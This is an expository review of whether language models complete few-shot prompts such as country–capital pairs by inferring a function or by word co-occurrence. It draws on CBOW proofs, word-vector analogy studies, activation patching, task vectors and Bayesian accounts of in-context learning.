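# Do language models infer functions from in-context examples or complete familiar word associations?

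## Few-shot prompts and two explanations of why they work

A few-shot prompt gives a language model a few worked examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. In the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", each completed pair is a demonstration and Peru is the query. A language model answers "Lima". The prompt contains no instruction to name capitals, so the demonstrations must have led the model to that answer. There are two main explanations of how they do this.

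On the function account, the model forms an internal representation of the relation "capital of" from the first two pairs, then applies it to Peru. In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, so here f(x) is the capital of country x. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, describe few-shot prompting in these terms and compare it to analogy problems such as "Paris is to France as London is to what?". In 2013, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* posed a similar problem, "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", to a system that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. The system's answer was the word whose vector was closest to the vector for Berlin minus the one for Germany plus the one for France.

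The association account explains the answer without a rule. It relies on co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other in the training text. "Peru" often appears near "Lima", but also near "Andes", "llama" and "Machu Picchu". "Paris" and "Tokyo" often appear near the names of other capitals. "Lima" is associated with both "Peru" and the other capitals, so the model can choose it without representing "capital of". Such an answer is idiomatic in the sense that it follows a habitual pairing, like that of "Paris" and "France" in "Paris, France". Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, proved that a much simpler kind of model, which learns only which words share a sentence, can complete prompts of this form under certain assumptions about its training data. They add that the proof does not show that modern language models work this way.

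### Training and in-context learning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text that may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for examining models, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer answer, it appends one token to the text and runs again. "The model answers Lima" is therefore shorthand for saying that, after the last colon, the first token of "Lima" has a higher probability than any other token.

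The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model on raw text, mostly from the web, changing the weights step by step to improve its next-token predictions. As Wibisono and Wang point out, this text probably contains few sequences that look like a few-shot prompt, and nobody adds a training objective for completing them. This is partly why the ability to complete such prompts came as a surprise.

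In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task that only the prompt specifies, with no change to its weights. The term comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically put 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt. Atkinson and Harsha (2024) note in *In-context Learning* that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had shown early signs of the same behaviour.

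Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the demonstrations (task learning) or only recognises tasks it met in training (task recognition). They expected the answer to vary by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, while using a made-up word looked more like learning on the spot. Naming capitals is closer to translation, because the examples "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" don't reveal the capital of Peru.

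### Why a correct answer decides nothing

The demonstrations contain no information about Peru, so on both accounts the model's weights must already link Peru to Lima. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) lists country–capital among eleven tasks that require stored knowledge of the world, separately from tasks such as capitalising a word, which a rule about characters can solve.

A model can have the fact in its weights and still not produce it, because the weights link Peru to many things and the prompt "Peru:" alone doesn't indicate which one to supply. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) report how much the demonstrations contribute. For six tasks, including country–capital, they kept only the queries that a model answered correctly after ten demonstrations, then removed the demonstrations. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion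 weights, then answered 5.5 per cent of the queries correctly on average. Llama 2, an open model from 2023 with 70 billion weights, answered 8.2 per cent correctly.

The gap is much smaller when the query itself makes clear what kind of answer is wanted. Brown and colleagues report that on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no demonstrations and 71.2 per cent with many. A quiz question states its relation in words, while in "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" only the demonstrations indicate it.

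Some recent work treats storing a fact and retrieving it as separate things for a model to learn. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) uses 2,000 invented country–capital pairs, so the experimenters control all the training text about them. It compares models whose earlier training presented facts in five forms of request, such as a question followed by its answer, with models whose earlier training presented the same facts only as statements.

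The two accounts disagree about how two demonstrations lead a model to pick Lima from all the words associated with Peru. On the function account, the demonstrations specify a relation, and Lima is the word that stands in that relation to Peru. On the association account, the demonstrations raise the scores of roughly the whole output set, the set of all possible answers under the relation, which here means all the capitals. The query separately raises the scores of words associated with Peru, and Lima belongs to both groups. Testing a hundred more countries would not distinguish the two accounts, as long as each country's capital is also the capital that most often appears beside its name.

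The opening prompt is also a poor test because Paris, Tokyo and Lima are the largest cities in their countries as well as the capitals. A model would answer "Lima" whether it had inferred "capital of", inferred "largest city of", or simply produced the most talked-about city in Peru. To separate the explanations, researchers need prompts on which they predict different answers, or a way to observe what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer.

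### Looking inside the model

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 has 80. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Todd and colleagues write the update at the last position of the prompt as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

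where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head number $j$. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Attention heads move information between positions, always from earlier text to later text. At the final colon, a head can read from the positions of "Peru" or "Paris".

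Because a layer's contributions add up, researchers can isolate the output of a single head, remove it, or add it to a different run of the model. Only attention heads carry information across positions, so whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer about capitals must pass through them. This is true under both the function account and the association account, which differ on what information the heads carry.

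Researchers can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers by reading it, so they need a way to translate it. One method that takes little compute is the logit lens. After the last layer, a transformer converts its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer. The resulting ranked list of tokens is roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the list for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 had "France" first and "Paris" third.

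Lincroft and colleagues also describe a related case from a workshop for philosophy graduate students, in which one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate vectors, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is weak evidence that a familiar word pairing overrode the male-to-female relation, because it comes from a single prompt and "pilot" has no obvious female counterpart.

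The method has two limits. A word that ranks first in a middle layer may play no part in the final answer, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word. The second limit matters especially for relations. "Capital of" is not a phrase that should come next after "Peru:", so a vector that represented it might translate into nothing readable. It might also translate into a list of capitals, but a vector that only favoured capital names would produce the same list.

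To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another and see what changes. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs the second prompt normally. In a third run, the experimenter uses the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the vector saved from the Eiffel Tower run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measures the effect by comparing the probability of "Paris" with and without the patch. If "Paris" becomes the most likely completion, that one vector was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks.

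A vector can be enough to restore the right answer without being necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the test also has a reverse form, in which the experimenter puts a vector from the wrong prompt into a run that was producing the right answer and checks whether the answer breaks. The two tests can give different results when two heads do the same job and either can cover for the other. Restoring one head brings the answer back, but disrupting one does no damage, so an experimenter who ran only the second test would conclude that neither head mattered.

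Patching only detects what differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines what it can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give a pair that suits relations well, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark stays the same and the attribute changes, so a successful patch locates the part of the model that determines which attribute to recall. The few-shot version would keep the query and change the demonstrations. One could run "France: euro, Japan: yen, Peru:", where the correct answer is "sol", and patch in a vector from the run on capitals. If the answer changed to "Lima", that vector would contain what the demonstrations contributed.

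Even that result would be ambiguous. The vector might represent "capital of", or it might only make the names of capitals more likely, with "Peru" determining which one the model outputs. Todd and colleagues, who used a form of patching to extract what they call function vectors, faced the same question about what their vectors contain.

### What depends on the answer

The two accounts have different implications for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. If the model represents the relation, researchers could find that representation and read it to check which task the model is carrying out without relying on its output, or change it to make the model carry out another task. Todd and colleagues hope that work of this kind will make models easier to audit and control, but they warn that the same knowledge would let someone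 insert functions that cause bad behaviour. If the association account is right, the model has no such representation. What looks like one skill would be many separate associations between words, and changing the skill would mean changing those associations.

The answer also affects what few-shot success implies about learning in general. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that older machine-learning systems learned poorly from a few examples, and that people took this as evidence that humans learn by quickly building models of a situation and that recognising patterns is not enough. Language models are good at few-shot tasks, but whether that counts against the older argument depends on whether they infer anything from the examples.

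The two explanations differ on how far a test result generalises. If models infer a function, a model that completes well-known pairs correctly should also complete obscure ones, provided it has stored the facts, because the same relation applies to all of them. If models rely on word associations, success on each pair depends on how strongly its words are associated, so a model could fail on a rare pair even though it has stored the fact and answers correctly when asked in plain words.

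Wibisono and Wang ran a test that shows how hard it is to choose between the two explanations from accuracy alone. They gave Llama 2 prompts with six countries and their capitals, followed by a seventh country. In every prompt, three of the six capitals were not their country's largest city, so "largest city of" could not fit the demonstrations. The model was right 96 per cent of the time when the seventh country's capital was its largest city and 58 per cent when it was not. Word association would explain this drop, because bigger cities appear more often in text, which can lead the model to answer "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". But a model that had inferred "capital of" would show the same drop if it had only weakly learned which cities are the capitals of countries like Australia.

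## How far word co-occurrence alone can go

"Association" can mean at least three things, which differ in how much of few-shot prompting they could explain. The narrowest is pair association, the tie between a query and its answer. Researchers often measure it with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other, and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the frequencies of the two words. PMI is zero when the words appear together as often as they would by chance. Dividing by the frequencies keeps "the" from ranking as the closest associate of every country. Pair association alone can't explain why a model answers "Lima" for "Peru" after the example "France: Paris", because a predictor that uses only "Peru" would give the same answer after "France: euro".

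Primed association also counts the answer's associations with the rest of the prompt, so "Paris" and "Tokyo" raise the score of "Lima" more than that of "sol", Peru's currency. Most people who doubt that a model has inferred a rule have this version in mind.

The broadest version uses regularities across the whole co-occurrence table, which has a row and a column for every word and a PMI value in each cell. Pair association uses one cell, and primed association adds up a few. But there are also patterns across rows. "Lima" might score higher than "Peru" with words like "mayor" and "suburb", and "Paris" might differ from "France" in the same way. A system that compresses the table into short vectors can pick up that shared difference, even though no single cell contains it.

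### A model that ignores word order

To find out what the narrower kinds of association can do, Wibisono and Wang studied a continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, had introduced CBOW as a cheap way to learn word vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it. Each word $w$ has two vectors, $v_w$ for when it is part of the context and $u_w$ for when it is a candidate for the gap. In Wibisono and Wang's version, the context is the rest of the sentence. For a sentence of $I$ words, the probability that word $k$ fills position $i$ is

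$$p(x_i=k\mid x_{-i})\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{u_k^\top\sum_{j\neq i}v_{x_j}}{I-1}\right)$$

The model averages the context vectors and compares the average with each candidate. Shuffling the prompt doesn't change the scores, because an average doesn't depend on order. The model is also an additive scorer, meaning that each candidate's score is a sum of separate contributions from the context words. "Peru" therefore adds the same amount to the score for "Lima" whether the demonstrations are about capitals or currencies.

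Theorem 1 in their paper covers the simplest training data. There are $K$ country–capital pairs and $L$ other words, which serve as filler. Every training sentence has one pair and $n$ fillers. The model has large enough vectors and trains on squared error, which compares its score for each word with 1 for the right word and 0 for the rest. After $\ell$ demonstrations and a new country, it gives the right capital exactly when

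$$2\ell+1<\frac{KL(n+1)^3}{n(n+1)\,\bigl[(K+L)\,n+K(n+1)\bigr]-2n^4}$$

The left side is the number of words in the prompt. With 10 pairs, 20 fillers and sentences of 8 words, so that $n=6$, the right side is 68,600 divided by 7,908, or about 8.67. A prompt with three demonstrations has seven words, which is within the bound. A prompt with four has nine, which exceeds the bound, so the model outputs a filler.

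More examples make the answer worse because each demonstration word lowers the capital's score and raises the score of every filler. Solving the proof's equations for these values shows that the query adds about 0.50 to the score of its capital. Each demonstration word subtracts about 0.04 from that score, because in the training data no country or capital ever shares a sentence with a word from another pair. Every word in the prompt adds about 0.04 to the score of each filler. The capital therefore scores higher than a filler after two demonstrations (0.34 versus 0.21) but lower after four (0.18 versus 0.39).

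These scores also imply a limit of about 6.53, which is stricter than the published one and allows only two demonstrations. The limits differ because one entry in the published proof has the wrong sign, and correcting it removes the term $-2n^4$. Wibisono and Wang's simulations with squared error fit either limit, since they tested even numbers of demonstrations and found perfect accuracy with two and zero accuracy with four. With an unlimited supply of fillers, both formulas give a bound of 13.6 for 10 pairs, which allows six demonstrations.

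Theorem 1 is a result about pair association. The model in the theorem does best without demonstrations, whereas Llama 2 failed most of Todd and colleagues' queries without them. The artificial data gives each country only one partner, so demonstrations aren't needed to show which partner is wanted.

### Results depend on the mix of training sentences

Language models are trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that actually appears. When Wibisono and Wang switched to this loss, accuracy depended heavily on how many pairs each sentence contained. They also ran a "corrupted" version of each mix, in which half the pairs had one member replaced by a filler. The table gives accuracy after three demonstrations, with vectors of 100 numbers.

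| Training sentences | Intact pairs | Half the pairs broken |
|---|---|---|
| All with one pair | 0 | 0 |
| All with two pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Half with none, half with one | 0.99 | 0 |
| Half with none, half with two | 1 | 1 |
| Half with one, half with two | 1 | 0.01 |
| A third each with none, one and two | 1 | 1 |

Wibisono and Wang treat the zeros in the top two rows as an artefact of the loss function and point out that real text would never have a pair in every sentence. That is fair, but it doesn't explain the zero for broken pairs in the third row. The training text for that row, in which many sentences contain no pair and some mention a country without its capital, seems fairly ordinary, yet the model trained on it was always right with no demonstrations and always wrong with two. The mixes that worked best included sentences with no pair as well as sentences with two.

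Sentences with two pairs matter even more when a word has more than one possible completion. In Theorem 2, every country has both a capital and a currency, and each training sentence contains either two country–capital pairs or two country–currency pairs, along with fillers. The trained model scores the new country's capital above its currency after demonstrations of capitals, and the reverse after demonstrations of currencies.

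The proof compares how much each word in the prompt contributes to "Lima" and to "sol". "Peru", "France" and "Japan" each contribute equally to both, because capitals and currencies are symmetric in the data, so their contributions cancel. "Paris" and "Tokyo" contribute more to "Lima", because capitals shared sentences with other capitals in training and never with currencies. The model therefore switches between the two tasks by primed association alone, without representing either relation.

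Theorem 2 only ranks the capital against the currency, so a filler could still rank above both. Wibisono and Wang call the full calculation extremely tedious and use simulations to check this possibility. Accuracy was perfect on both tasks when some training sentences had two pairs and others had one or none. When half the sentences had one pair and half had none, the model chose between capital and currency at about chance level, because it had never seen two capitals in the same sentence.

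In one variation, Wibisono and Wang made some fillers four times as likely as others to appear in sentences about capitals, and did the same for currencies. This restored the model's ability to choose between the two tasks, and accuracy with 100-number vectors rose to 100 per cent on both. Two capitals still never appeared in the same sentence, but they now tended to appear with the same fillers, which was enough for one capital to make another a more likely prediction.

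### The same text, two kinds of model

Wibisono and Wang also trained CBOW and a small transformer, with five layers and two attention heads per layer, on 1,770 short English passages. The passages contained the capitals of ten countries and their three-letter Olympic codes, such as GAB for Gabon. A code always came directly after its country, while a capital could appear anywhere in the sentence. The table shows accuracy on few-shot prompts.

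| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW, capitals | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| CBOW, codes | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Transformer, capitals | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Transformer, codes | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

CBOW's accuracy on codes rises as the prompt includes more codes, as expected from priming. The transformer does very well on codes and poorly on capitals, probably because only the codes were arranged in training as they are in the prompts. In a second corpus, each one-pair sentence began with the capital and ended with the country. A transformer trained on that corpus scored zero whether it was given one, two, three, four or five demonstrations, although every country appeared with its capital many times.

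These results support Wibisono and Wang's caveat that their proofs don't show how transformers complete such prompts. The small transformer was trained on the same co-occurrences as CBOW but couldn't use them to answer the prompts. However, it was far smaller than any practical language model and was trained on almost no text, so its failures are weak evidence about how Llama 2 completes the same prompt.

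A model that ignores word order can't do some few-shot tasks. Wibisono and Wang give the example of naming a word's first letter. "Elephant" doesn't particularly tend to appear in the same sentence as the letter "e", so the model can't rely on an association between the two. They analysed a simplified version in which the model is given three different tokens and must repeat the first. After "a b c" the answer is "a", and after "b a c" it is "b". A one-layer model without position information receives the same input in both cases, a "c" preceded by an unordered "a" and "b", so it gives the same output and must get at least one wrong.

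In their experiments, a one-layer transformer without position information scored 30 per cent on this task. With position information it scored 100 per cent, as long as each token had come first somewhere in training. A five-layer transformer scored 89 per cent without position information, because a token's vector in the first layer depends on which tokens came before it, and later layers can use that to recover the order.

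Information about word order wasn't always enough for models to infer a new pattern from the prompt. Models trained on sequences of the form "a b a" and then shown "a b b", "c d d", "e f" continued with "e" instead of "f", following the trained pattern despite two examples of a different one. Capitals are therefore a favourable case for the association account, since the training text contains the pairs needed to complete the prompt.

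### Relations as directions between word vectors

CBOW was one of two methods that Mikolov and colleagues used to produce word vectors. The other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Both learn only from which words appear near which, yet the resulting vectors could solve analogies by arithmetic. Given a pair $a:a^*$ and a new word $b$, the offset method answers with the word $x$ that maximises

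$$\cos(x,\;a^*-a+b)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For the Peru prompt, the sum is Paris minus France plus Peru.

Subtracting France from Paris before adding Peru makes this different from primed association, which would only add Paris to Peru. If Paris minus France equals Tokyo minus Japan, and the same holds for every country, then a single vector represents "capital of". Adding that vector to any country would give its capital, so the addition would literally be a function, learned entirely from word co-occurrence.

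Mikolov and colleagues tested word vectors on 19,544 analogy questions about capitals, currencies, plurals, verb forms and other relations. With vectors of 640 numbers, skip-gram correctly answered 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar. CBOW scored 24 and 64 per cent. These scores are far above chance, because only an exact match counted and the vocabulary had 82,000 words. Researchers widely took them as evidence that word vectors encode relations as consistent offsets.

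Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that much of the success came from simple word similarity. The standard procedure excludes the question's three words as answers. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to $a^*-a+b$ was $b$ in 93 per cent of cases and $a^*$ in another 5 per cent. The offset was usually too small to move the result away from $b$. With the three words excluded, the method often just returned the closest neighbour of $b$, which is the right answer for many relations.

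Linzen measured this with baselines that leave out or reverse parts of the sum. One baseline ignored the example pair and returned the nearest neighbour of $b$, which solved 70 per cent of the plurals. Another moved in the opposite direction, from plural to singular, and still solved 45 per cent. A third left out the subtraction and returned the word closest to $a^*+b$. For capitals, that is the word closest to both "Paris" and "Peru", which is primed association with one demonstration.

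Linzen compared three sets of skip-gram vectors, each trained with a different number of neighbouring words on each side as context. The figures are average accuracies across the 14 question types. Each of the two baseline figures is the full method's score minus that baseline's reported shortfall.

| Context on each side | Full offset | Without subtraction | Nearest neighbour of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
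| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

With the wider contexts, adding the two words' vectors achieves slightly more than half of the full method's accuracy. With the narrowest context, it achieves less than a quarter, so the offset must contribute most of the rest. Linzen's results therefore weaken the claim about consistent offsets but don't refute it.

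Reversing the questions gave another reason for caution. If "capital of" is one fixed offset, adding it and subtracting it should work equally well. But accuracy on well-known capitals was 90 per cent from city to country, as in Athens to Greece, and 53 per cent from country to city, the direction used in the Peru prompt. Across the question types, the change in the offset method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline's accuracy.

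In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers et al. (2017) found the same dependence on similarity in the offset method and in two methods that perform better. They argue against treating vector offsets as a model of linguistic relations at all. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), reports that the offset method identifies fewer analogies correctly as the two words in a relation become less similar.

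Later work looked for a weaker regularity, offsets that point in the same direction but may differ in length. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) derives a condition on the text that produces it. The condition compares two word pairs, such as king and queen, and man and woman. Each pair has a list of differences, which records how much more often every word in the vocabulary appears near the first word of the pair than near the second, relative to how common each of the two is. If one pair's list is a constant multiple of the other's, the two offsets are parallel under the paper's training method, which pulls together words that co-occur and pushes apart words that don't.

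Wikipedia text roughly meets this condition for true analogies, whose lists matched much more closely than those for shuffled pairs or random words. The match was nearly perfect when "prevent" and "preventing" were compared with "follow" and "following", but absent when "monkey" and "infant" were compared with "fox" and "cub". A relation can therefore appear in text as a shared difference in which words occur nearby, though this pattern is much clearer for some relations than for others.

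### Relations that survive without their pairs

If the trace of a relation is spread over the whole vocabulary, it shouldn't depend on the related words appearing together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, try to explain a finding of this kind, which they credit to Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020). After one deletes every sentence that contains both a masculine word and its feminine counterpart, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", vectors trained on the remaining text still solve the analogy king − queen + woman = man.

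Korchinski and colleagues explain this with a model in which each word is a list of attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not royal and male or female. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, attribute $k$ has a strength $s_k$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the chance of two words meeting by $1+s_k$ if they share its value and by $1-s_k$ if they don't. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so

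$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},\text{queen})=\log(1+s_{\text{royal}})+\log(1-s_{\text{gender}})$$

The analogy follows because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The PMIs of "king" and "queen" with any third word contain the same royalty term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference depends only on the third word's gender, and it is the same for "man" and "woman". The table's rows for "man" and "woman" therefore differ in the same way as its rows for "king" and "queen", and vectors that reproduce the table have the same offset for both pairs.

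Deleting the direct pairs does little damage because they take up so little of the table. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 cells. The pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 cells, or 0.4 per cent. The remaining cells still reflect gender through the other words that "king" and "queen" appear with. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, as the number of attributes grows, the effect of the deletion becomes negligible relative to the main patterns in the table, provided that no two of those patterns are equally strong.

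They also tested the idea on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. For each relation, they set the PMI of its word pairs to zero, as though the paired words co-occurred only by chance. Accuracy fell very little. Setting PMI to zero is a milder intervention than removing sentences, because removing a sentence also changes the counts of all its other words. The paper doesn't report Linzen's baselines for the altered table either. "King" and "queen" would still be close neighbours after this change because they appear with many of the same words, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from closeness rather than from the offset.

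The attribute model fits gender better than it fits capitals. To represent "Peru" and "Lima", the model would need one attribute that separates countries from cities and another that has a different value for each country. Korchinski and colleagues regard attributes with more than two values as a straightforward extension, but they work out only a version with three. They acknowledge that real words have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies, which their model leaves out.

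Even with those limits, the result undermines the contrast between "mere statistics" and real relations that often frames the debate about few-shot prompts. A vector for "male to female" can come from co-occurrence counts alone, even when those counts exclude every pair it relates. Evidence that a model learned from word statistics therefore doesn't show that it lacks a representation of the relation. Researchers have since reported similar vector arithmetic inside transformers.

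The association account differs from the function account only if it means that the model adds up separate associations, from "Peru" to "Lima" and from "Paris" and "Tokyo" to "Lima", without using anything the country–capital pairs have in common. CBOW completes prompts this way, and Theorem 2 shows that it can still switch tasks when the examples change. A model that computes an offset from the examples and applies it to "Peru" works differently, even if it learned that offset from the same text.

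## What inferring a function means and where the predictions differ

Correct answers fit both accounts, so a definition of inferring a function must also cover how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. Researchers usually define a task by its answers alone. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) treats a task $t$ as a mapping $g_t$ from input words to output words, and a model answers a query $x$ correctly if its most probable next word is $g_t(x)$.

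Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wrote that claim as an equation. With $D$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query, it is

$$T([D,x])=f\bigl(x;\,A(D)\bigr)$$

$T$ is the whole model. $A$ turns the demonstrations into a vector without access to the query, and $f$ applies that vector to the query without direct access to the demonstrations. A transformer doesn't have to work like this, because attention heads at the end of the prompt can read both. It could compare the query with each demonstration and copy the answer from the most similar one, a method called nearest neighbour. For Peru, this would give "Paris" or "Tokyo", so it can't explain how models name capitals. Nearest neighbour can work well when the same few answers recur, as in sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

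Put in words, the function account requires four things:

1. The model represents the relation separately from the query. The same representation of "capital of" serves Peru, Kenya and Norway.
2. The demonstrations determine that representation, so examples of currencies produce a different one.
3. The representation works on inputs that don't appear in the demonstrations.
4. The relation and the input can be exchanged independently. Exchanging "capital of" for "currency of" changes "Lima" to "sol", and exchanging Peru for Kenya changes "Lima" to "Nairobi".

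To check that a representation is separate from the query, Hendel and colleagues take it from a prompt that ends with a different query. A vector meant for "Corn" comes from a prompt that ends with "Plum", so it can't contain anything about corn. They then insert the vector into a run that contains "Corn" and no demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds the requirement that the inserted vector bring accuracy close to the few-shot level and above the level the model reaches without demonstrations.

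A separate representation can still have a different effect on each query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried to reproduce the change that 30 demonstrations make to a model's internal vector. A single constant vector couldn't reproduce it, because the change varied from query to query. This is evidence against the idea that demonstrations push every query the same way, but it is compatible with the function account, since one relation applied to different countries should give different results.

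The new inputs a function is applied to can be more or less similar to the examples. If the examples in the prompt are countries, the smallest step is to another country. Lampinen and colleagues also ask whether a model that has learned a function over integers could apply it to fractions or, by analogy, to letters or subway stops. Giving examples about months and then asking about a weekday requires a small step of that kind.

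### Stored facts can still make up a function

A list of memorised pairs, such as countries and their capitals, is a function as long as it gives each input one output, even if no formula connects them. Lampinen and colleagues take a similar view of few-shot prompts. They compare functions defined item by item, which might map "dog" to 1 and "cat" to 2, with more unified ones, such as "capital of". The two kinds may call for different reasoning, but in both cases the model has to infer a relation and apply it to a new instance.

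The facts can be arranged as a table:

| | Capital | Largest city | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Lima | Lima | sol |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | lira |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | dollar |

On the function account, the model's knowledge works like a table with a row for each country and a column for each relation, such as capital or currency. The demonstrations select the column and the query selects the row. Every value in the table can be a memorised fact, as long as the model has an internal marker for the column and uses the same marker for every row. A model without such a marker could still memorise, separately for each country, which answer to give when the prompt contains capitals and which to give when it contains currencies. The two models would give the same answers for countries memorised this way, but they would differ after being taught the capital of a new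 country. The model with a column marker could use the fact in a few-shot prompt, provided it had stored the fact under that column. The other model would first have to learn to give that answer when the prompt contains capitals.

A table can also have gaps, so the function account predicts high accuracy only on the countries whose capitals the model has stored. Experimenters can identify these countries by asking the model in plain words for each country's capital.

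On the association account, the demonstrations make every word in a column more likely. This can have the same effect as selecting the column for capitals and currencies, because the two columns share no words. It fails only when two columns contain the same words in a different order.

### Choosing between relations that fit the examples

"France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" fits both "capital of" and "largest city of". A model that infers relations therefore needs a way to handle several candidates at once. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do this by weighing the candidates according to how well they fit the prompt. In a simplified form, the probability of an answer $y$ is

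$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_f p(f\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,f)$$

Here $p(f\mid D)$ is the probability that $f$ is the intended relation, given the demonstrations, and $p(y\mid x,f)$ is the probability that the answer to $x$ is $y$ if $f$ is the intended relation. By Bayes' rule, $p(f\mid D)$ is proportional to the prior probability of $f$ multiplied by the probability $f$ gives each demonstrated answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts by giving "capital of" a probability of 50 per cent, "largest city of" 30 and "currency of" 20. Under each relation, the correct answer has a probability of 90 per cent and any other particular word 1 per cent. The examples "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" practically rule out "currency of". "Capital of" rises to 62.5 per cent and "largest city of" to 37.5. Their ratio stays five to three because both fit the examples equally well. For Turkey, the model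 then gives Ankara about 57 per cent and Istanbul 34. If the prompt also includes "Australia: Canberra", "capital of" rises to over 99 per cent, and the model gives Ankara 89 per cent and Istanbul less than 2.

The simplified equation leaves the query out of $p(f\mid D)$, which expresses in terms of probability the requirement that the relation be separate from the query. Xie and colleagues' equation conditions on the whole prompt, including the query. This is more realistic because the word "Peru" itself suggests that the task concerns countries.

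Xie and colleagues also use "concept" to mean something broader than a relation. Their concept belongs to a whole document and determines which kinds of word tend to follow which. A Wikipedia biography, for example, typically goes from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. They suggest that the same ability lets GPT-3 complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

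Such a prompt differs from normal text, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that inference can succeed anyway. Each example shifts the odds towards the right concept, and each unnatural jump can add some error. If the evidence in an example outweighs the error for every rival concept, the rivals' odds shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and the prediction approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the right concept was among those that generated the text, so it doesn't cover learning a new concept.

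The Bayesian equation can hold even if the function account is false, because $f$ could be something much looser than a function. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later proposal that in-context learning is a form of topic modelling. A topic makes some words more likely than others. If the topic "capitals" only multiplies the strength of each word's association with Peru by how typical the word is of the topic, the equation just restates primed association. The equation supports the function account only if $f$ determines which answer goes with which input.

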